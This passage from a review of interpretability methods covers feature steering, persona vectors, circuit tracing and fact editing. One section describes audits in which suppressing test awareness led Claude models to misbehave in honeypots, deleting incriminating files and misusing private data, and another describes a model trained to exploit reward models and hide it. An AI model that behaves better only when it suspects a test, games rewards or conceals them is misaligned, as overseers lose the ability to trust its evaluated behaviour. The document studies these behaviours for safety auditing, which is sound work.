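The other feature fires on functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another function that adds. The researchers clamped it to 5 times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies its two inputs. The correct output for inputs 1 and 2 is 2, but the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

This resembles an interchange intervention, because the hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer. However, one pair of small numbers is a weak test. Testing a few hundred pairs whose product and sum differ, such as 4 and 6 (24 and 10), would show how often the model switches to addition. Clamping a feature for subtraction would also help, and should give −2 for 4 and 6.

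Templeton and colleagues also compared features with difference-in-means vectors built from only one or two examples of each kind. They chose seven cases where steering with a feature had already worked, which biased the comparison towards features. The difference-in-means vectors did about as well in two cases and failed in five. The researchers expected vectors built from more examples to do better, perhaps as well as the features.

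### Features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used benchmarks rather than single examples to study steering with 29 features related to social bias and politics. It tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and checked the model's general ability with two tests, one covering many school and university subjects and one on medical research. Accuracy changed little for any feature between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

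Even within the safe range, features affected biases that their labels didn't mention. The table gives the change as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Effect its label suggests | Effect its label does not suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50 points | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6 points |

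A feature specifically about immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, so the abortion feature steered them more strongly. The abortion feature didn't seem to activate on text about immigration, so a researcher who had looked only at what activates it would have missed this effect.

It was also hard to tell from a feature's label whether amplifying it would raise or lower bias. Amplifying the "gender bias awareness" feature, which fires on discussions of gender bias, raised the measured bias, though one might expect more awareness to reduce it. Anthropic suggests that the change made the model put too much emphasis on gender, which the benchmark counted as bias.

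Two other features looked more useful. Amplifying "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the benchmark. At a factor of 5, "multiple perspectives" cut the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent. Accuracy on the benchmark held up for "multiple perspectives" but may have slipped slightly for "neutrality". This makes the "multiple perspectives" result easier to trust, because a model that answered at random would also show less bias.

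The same doubt applies to a feature for political neutrality, which raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent. Anthropic treats 50 per cent as neutral, but a model choosing between two answers at random would also reach it. Steering with random directions of the same size would help test this. If they also moved the share towards 50 per cent, the feature might only be making the model's answers less consistent.

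The 29 features do act as partial controls for one another, since the researchers ran every feature on every test. This makes the study stronger than the bridge demonstration as evidence about side effects, and it is the main reason to doubt that each feature controls only the concept in its label. But the researchers steered the user's question as well as the reply, so the results can't show whether a feature changed the model's opinions or its reading of the question. (In preliminary tests, prompts had effects that were about as specific.)

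### Persona vectors

Someone who already knows which trait they want to change doesn't have to search an SAE for it. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model uses the description to write contrasting instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid, and questions that could bring out the trait. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for replies with the trait and for replies without it.

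Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. But the contrast used to find the vector comes from instructions, so the vector may partly represent playing a role on request. To distinguish the trait from role-playing, a researcher could check whether activations also move along the vector when a model flatters someone without being told to. The researcher could also compare the effects of steering with vectors for other instructed roles, such as a pirate.

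Persona vectors can also track how training changes a model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can shift a model's character by accident. To measure the drift, one records the average activation on the same prompts before and after training and takes the part of the change that lies along the persona vector:

$$s = \hat v \cdot (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})$$

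Suppose *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8) is the sycophancy vector, scaled to length 1. If a dataset shifts the average activation by (1.5, 2), then *s* = 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which predicts more sycophancy. A shift of (2, −1.5) is just as large but gives *s* = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, which predicts no increase.

This use of persona vectors can show only an association. A close match between *s* and later sycophancy would be a useful warning, but heavy training might increase both without one causing the other. *s* should therefore predict sycophancy better than either the total size of the change or the drift along vectors for unrelated traits.

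Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training. They steered the model *towards* the unwanted trait while it learned from the new data, then stopped when training ended. Steering should already supply the trait, so training should change the weights less to produce it. A fair test needs a second model trained with equally strong steering in a random direction, because any disturbance might slow learning. It should also check that both models learned the useful content of the data equally well.

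Other researchers have built ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each trait. The textbook describes how adding these vectors can combine traits. Each combination needs its own test, because adding Hewitt's specially trained vectors together had an unrelated effect.

### Suppressing test awareness before release

Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic checked whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

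Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the 14 directions that the researchers suppressed. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations at the ends of two paired prompts. The best-matched pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", which differ in only one word. In another pair, only one prompt included a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing, so the resulting vector could represent almost anything about that statement, including its mention of an assistant.

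The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token. The main test used 100 "honeypots", situations that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Replies that mention a test, no push | Misaligned actions, no push | Highest rate with a direction suppressed | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
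| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but most produced misaligned actions in 1 to 5 per cent of cases or in none. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features, which reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions.

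If each random feature ran on all 100 honeypots, the random features produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 replies. Suppose suppressing a test-related direction produces one misaligned action in 100 replies. If the direction made no difference, that action would have had a 1 in 11 chance of falling among those 100 replies, so a rate of 1 per cent is weak evidence of an effect. For eight misaligned actions, the chance that all would fall there is roughly 1 in 200 million, though this treats the replies as fully independent, which they aren't. Some directions therefore had an effect that an arbitrary SAE feature didn't.

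The control is less complete for the four vectors from pairs of prompts. The researchers gave the random features the same length as the ten test-related features, but they didn't standardise the lengths of the four vectors. Some of these may have changed the model's activations more than any of the random features did, so a fairer comparison would use random vectors matched in length to each of the four.

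It is also unclear what the effective directions represent. Anthropic doubts that they carry concepts related to good or bad conduct, a rival explanation that Nanda and colleagues also raised, because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features seem to be about ethics. Another possible explanation is that steering damages the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering.

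Some of the directions may also make the model less suspicious in general. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" would help it recognise scams and harmful requests as well as tests. Suppressing this feature in longer simulated conversations increased several kinds of bad behaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions. In one conversation, the model trained a system on private user data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that this violated the policy, so the suppression didn't cause this behaviour by keeping the model from noticing the rule.

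Anthropic also tested the features without steering. It collected 1,000 replies to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model and used four of the features to predict which replies were misaligned. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. So test awareness probably explains only a small part of the ordinary variation in the model's behavior.

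The experiment measures what the model does when one direction is suppressed, which is an intervention. The auditors want to know what the model would have done in the same situation if it had believed the situation was real, which is closer to a counterfactual. Suppressing one direction may leave other signs of a test in place, and may remove caution that the model would have kept in a real situation. The rate of misbehaviour in use could therefore be higher or lower than 8 to 9 per cent.

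Anthropic used vectors from more closely matched prompts when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the auditors compared a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched control prompt, then added the resulting vectors at every layer. A strength of 1 meant adding a vector as long as the average activation in the middle layer. The auditors mostly kept the strength within 0.1, where the text generally remained coherent.

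Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card's conclusion that suppression led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Other tests showed limited effects. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests indicate, or that thinking about whether it is being tested may help it recognise misuse, in which case it would do the same in real conversations.

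As Zvi remarks, finding out which is right should not be very hard. One could run the model, with and without suppression, on unstaged harmful requests from real users. If the model normally refuses them and suppression makes it comply, the direction is part of its defence against misuse. If suppression changes the model's behaviour only in staged cases, the worry about unrealistic tests becomes stronger.

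Later audits found similar effects. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppression in Claude Mythos Preview also increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a modest effect on deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in earlier models.

Researchers don't know how any of these models behaves when it isn't being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a way around this problem. Researchers can train a model to act differently under evaluation, so that they know what suppression should reveal and can measure how often it does.

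### Natural language autoencoders

Auditors need to know what to look for before they can build a vector for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to suggest hypotheses directly from a model's activations. Like an SAE, an NLA summarises each activation, but it uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser *V* receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The reconstructor *R* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the squared error:

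$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The researchers first train both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. After the main training, the reconstructions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. However, the formula does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. The verbaliser often invents details, such as a historical source that is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

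Auditors used such imperfect descriptions in the Opus 4.6 audit to investigate why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt was one possible clue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. These examples strongly support the hypothesis, but retraining the model without them would test directly whether they caused the problem.

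Researchers can also turn a description into an intervention by editing it. When Opus 4.6 had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced rabbits with mice throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots" and "habit". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector:

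$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

They applied the vector only at the line break. When it was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

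A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt gave the model a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description at one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit mentioned a penalty, not odd numbers, it can't have worked just by promoting the answer.

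The vector might still have made the model more obedient to the user, who had asked for an odd number. To test this, one could have the user ask for any number. If the edit changes which numbers the model treats as rewarded, the model should still favour odd ones. The original behaviour is also fragile, since it depends on the size of the reward in the formula and didn't reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

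Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for test awareness that a model doesn't put into words. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and counted the reply as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test. Two ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent) met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test.

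The researchers checked the measure in two further ways. Steering towards test awareness raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This check is not fully independent, because steering adds a test-related direction to the same activations that the NLA describes. An NLA could detect that direction even if it had nothing to do with what the model believes. The second check avoids this problem. The researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, which lowered the measure or left it unchanged in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

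An NLA is easier to judge when researchers know what there is to find. In another experiment, the researchers had AI agents investigate a model that others had trained to exploit known flaws in how reward models score replies, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. This supports using NLAs to find hypotheses, but the results depended heavily on the choice of layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through described individual quirks but not what connected them.

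## Language models: testing a chain of steps

Clamping the bridge feature changed what Claude wrote about but didn't reveal the steps between the feature and the words. A hypothesis about a circuit specifies those steps, so an experimenter can test each link. Suppose a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state is Texas. Replacing the model's representation of Texas with its representation of California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Suppressing its representation of "capital" should leave the representation of Texas unchanged but change the kind of answer the model gives.

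### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

The classic example is GPT-2 Small's circuit for the "John and Mary" task, which is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model scored the right name, the indirect object, higher than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

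Their hypothesis is that the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups, of which these do most of the work:

| Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Look back to the first "John" and record its position |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Pick up that record and turn the name movers away from "John" |
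| Name movers | The last word | Look back at the remaining name and copy it to the output |

Two other groups of heads, including induction heads, supply the repetition signal by a different route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup heads copy the name if the name movers fail.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test the links. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the output that one head sends to one later part of the model with that head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. When they did this to the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the hypothesis predicts.

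They also tested whether the earlier heads pass on the repeated name itself or only its position. Altering the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads hurt the model at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is, which nobody could have learned by ablating them.

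If the model relies on detecting repeated names, as the circuit implies, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while inserting a similar sentence about John gave 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the MLPs, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

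### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the whole circuit by three criteria. Let *F*(*M*) be the average preference for the right name in the full model, and *F*(*C*) the same average when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated. For a set of heads *K* and a single head *v*,

$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

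$$\text{minimality} = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the model's preference. But a faithful circuit can still be missing parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit is perfectly faithful. If the researcher removes it from both the explanation and the model, the explanation predicts failure, but the model still succeeds using the other copy. Completeness requires the explanation and the model to perform similarly whichever set *K* is removed from both.

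The name circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. It failed the hardest test, in which they searched for the worst sets and found an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original preference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, it would have been the better explanation, but it diverged much further from the model when they removed random sets or whole groups.

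Minimality requires each head *v* to make a difference once some suitable set *K* is removed. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original preference. The test is fairly lenient, because the researchers could choose a different *K* for each head.

Nobody can check completeness exhaustively. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a full causal account of *n* parts requires interventions on every subset, or 2ⁿ runs. That is about 67 million runs for the 26 heads in the circuit and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads in the model.

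### Why backups make ablation misleading

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over. The researchers suspect that these backups come from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network.

Suppose the name movers add 3 to the score for "Mary" and the backups add 0.2, for a total of 3.2. If an experimenter removes the name movers, the backups rise to 3, so the total falls by only 0.2. That drop correctly measures the effect of removal, but it understates the 3 that the name movers contribute in an ordinary run. If the experimenter holds the backups at 0.2 while removing the name movers, the total falls by 3.

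Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turned this idea into a general method. They compare it to two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw. Her throw only makes a difference if one holds fixed that Billy's rock misses. In a model, they patch a set of parts *M* with values from another prompt *a′* and pin some later parts *W* at their values on the original prompt *a*:

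$$\text{effect} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Here *Y* is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one. Without pinning, the name movers in GPT-2 Small scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so a researcher would have ranked the backups as more important. Averaged over many choices of pinned parts, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' scores suggest that they contribute to the right answer even when the name movers are intact, unless the values from the other prompt push the model towards the wrong name.

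Pinning requires no list of backups, but stopping a behaviour does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by removing the main heads and then measuring how much more each remaining part matters. In the example above, removing the backups causes a drop of 0.2 while the name movers are present and 3 once they are gone, an increase of 2.8. The method recovered the known backups in GPT-2 Small and helped complete circuits in eight other models. According to the paper's theory, the second ablation is necessary because measurements of single parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

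Removing a circuit may also harm unrelated abilities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task, with 1 meaning as much damage as patching every head:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, D_{\text{target}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max(0, D_j)$$

If the target task loses 0.9 and four other tasks lose 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the net score is 0.9 minus the average loss on the other four, or 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The improvement on the last task counts as zero, so it can't offset the losses on the others. Across five tasks and three models, the search over sets of heads scored better on this measure than fast approximations and at least as well as exact patching of one head at a time.

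They also warn against assuming that a circuit is better when it recovers more performance, since a faithfulness of 120 per cent is a mismatch with the full model, just as 80 per cent is. For example, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attention head is a large unit, and a step such as "the state is Texas" may not correspond to one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a replacement model out of smaller features. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the MLPs will output from what they receive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

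$$a^{\ell} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

For a particular prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the features miss. A feature's direct influence on another feature is then its activation times a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. An attribution graph shows the most important of these contributions. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening on the original.

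In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a chain of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them.

| Change | Effect on other features | Answer |
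|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" barely changes | Not given |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Not given | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Not given | Sacramento |

The last row resembles an interchange intervention. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have changed the answer. The graph contains this shortcut as well as the two-step route, so the swap shows that the state can determine the answer, but not that the model relies on it entirely.

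The "California" features might also promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. To rule this out, one could ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and make the same swap. The answer should then be Los Angeles.

The two-step result doesn't depend on the transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by steering them. On a simpler task, making verbs agree with their subjects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons also destroyed almost all of the ability, which Arora and colleagues call completeness. This is an easier test than removing every possible subset.

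Arithmetic allows even more precise predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and they are also active when it predicts the year in certain journal citations. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The hypothesis requires this last digit, because 9 + 9 = 18. Results on the sum 36 + 59 were less consistent. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features gave 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against reading too much into the first.

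### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a similar couplet with Opus 4.6.

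If these features are a plan, changing them should alter the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the earlier words in the line to suit an ending in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" could produce a whole line that led up to that word. If the injection only made "green" more likely as the next word, we would expect "green" at the start of the line.

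The researchers made the same change at each token in turn, which is a good control, and it affected the final word only at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One of the published examples ends in "hare", so the count may have included near misses. In another, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green", which ends with the injected word but makes little sense.

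The injections show that the model can write towards a word chosen in advance, but not how often it does so without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement only partly reproduces the original model. On an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

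Adding the error terms guarantees that the replacement matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied, so the match isn't evidence for the graph. An error term can affect later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, error terms accounted for nearly everything on the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

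The unexplained share of influence grows with each link in a chain. If features account for 80 per cent of the influence at each of two successive links, they explain only 64 per cent of the whole path. One layer after an intervention, its effects in the replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

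The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can also miss the main step of a computation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" again. It doesn't show how the model came to attend to that earlier word, which is the main step in an induction circuit.

Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers hold the changed layers at their new values, so features within those layers automatically respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which favours the hypothesis. The published cases are successes, but the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers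 tried.

### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

Once researchers know where a step happens, that seems the obvious place to change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this with facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. The first is normal. In the second, they add noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal activation from the normal run:

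$$\text{tracing effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact as the model processes the name.

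To test this, they edited the weights of one such MLP, with a method called ROME. They treat the weight matrix *W* as a lookup table, in which the subject's name produces a key *k*<sub>\*</sub> and *W* turns it into a value. The edit makes the key produce a new value *v*<sub>\*</sub>, such as one that leads to "Paris":

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

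The edit uses the matrix *C*, which summarises the keys in ordinary text, to change the values of those keys as little as possible. In the simplest case, *C* is the identity. If the key (1, 0) produced (2, 0) and should now produce (0, 2), the edit changes its value by (−2, 2). The value of a key at right angles, (0, 1), does not change, while the value of a key of the same length 60 degrees away changes by half as much, (−1, 1). Editing one subject may therefore also change the model's output for subjects with similar keys.

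In tests on 7,500 invented facts, the edit made the new answer more likely than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more likely in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent. Edits to the middle layers generalised best, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that facts are stored there.

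*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas the earlier work had compared averages over many facts. It used 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these outside the layers that people usually edit, but editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the default for editing, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

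Those figures make the mismatch look slightly clearer than it is. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tests, including the original, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. It added only about 3 points even for the goal closest to tracing, which was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

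They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. If layers 16 to 20 together add 3 towards "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 towards "Paris" will outweigh them. Tracing is used to find which activations carry the fact in an ordinary run, whereas a successful edit at layer 6 shows that a new signal there can change the answer. It doesn't confirm that the fact was stored at layer 6, since the same edit at layer 13 would probably have worked too.

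To support a claim that a step happens at a particular location, an experiment should show that the same intervention fails elsewhere. The rhyme experiment did this, since the intervention worked only at the line break. Meng and colleagues' claim about the token is also better supported than their claim about the layer, because edits at tokens other than the last one in the subject's name generalised poorly or changed the model's answers about other subjects.

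Locating a behaviour can still suggest where to start when trying to control a model. In Anthropic's experiment with the two "green" features, for example, tracing what each feature connects to helped explain which one would change the answer. But you can only settle on a layer by trying the edit. And if Hase and colleagues are right about overriding, an edit that makes the model answer "Paris" may leave the old fact in place, and a differently worded question could still bring it out.

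## Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An edit to layer 6 can make a model answer "Paris" even if layer 6 never stored the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen, in which patching along a direction activates a pathway through the network that the model doesn't normally use. The output then changes as predicted, so the experiment seems to confirm a false hypothesis.

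### A patch that opens an unused route

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit passes information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is zero on every input.

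Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in readings from a run on 5. For the combined direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the reading rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)*v* = (2, 2, 0).

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
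| First and second combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the combined direction changes the output as well as patching the third unit does. It works because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to move the second unit away from zero. Patching either the first or the second unit separately has no effect.

Language models have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues searched the layer-8 MLP for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first in the "John and Mary" task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it gives the desired output. They chose this MLP because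 Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task, and they trained a second direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
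| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that the name movers don't read.)

The MLP column has two warning signs. One direction had a much larger effect than the whole MLP, and most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, and showed that weight edits like ROME closely resemble this kind of patch in many layers. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing hadn't located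 them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a genuine direction, such as the third unit of the toy network, can also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), which for the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that component alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect. By the same calculation, the combined direction keeps two fifths of its effect, so the supposed illusion does better on the test than the genuine direction.

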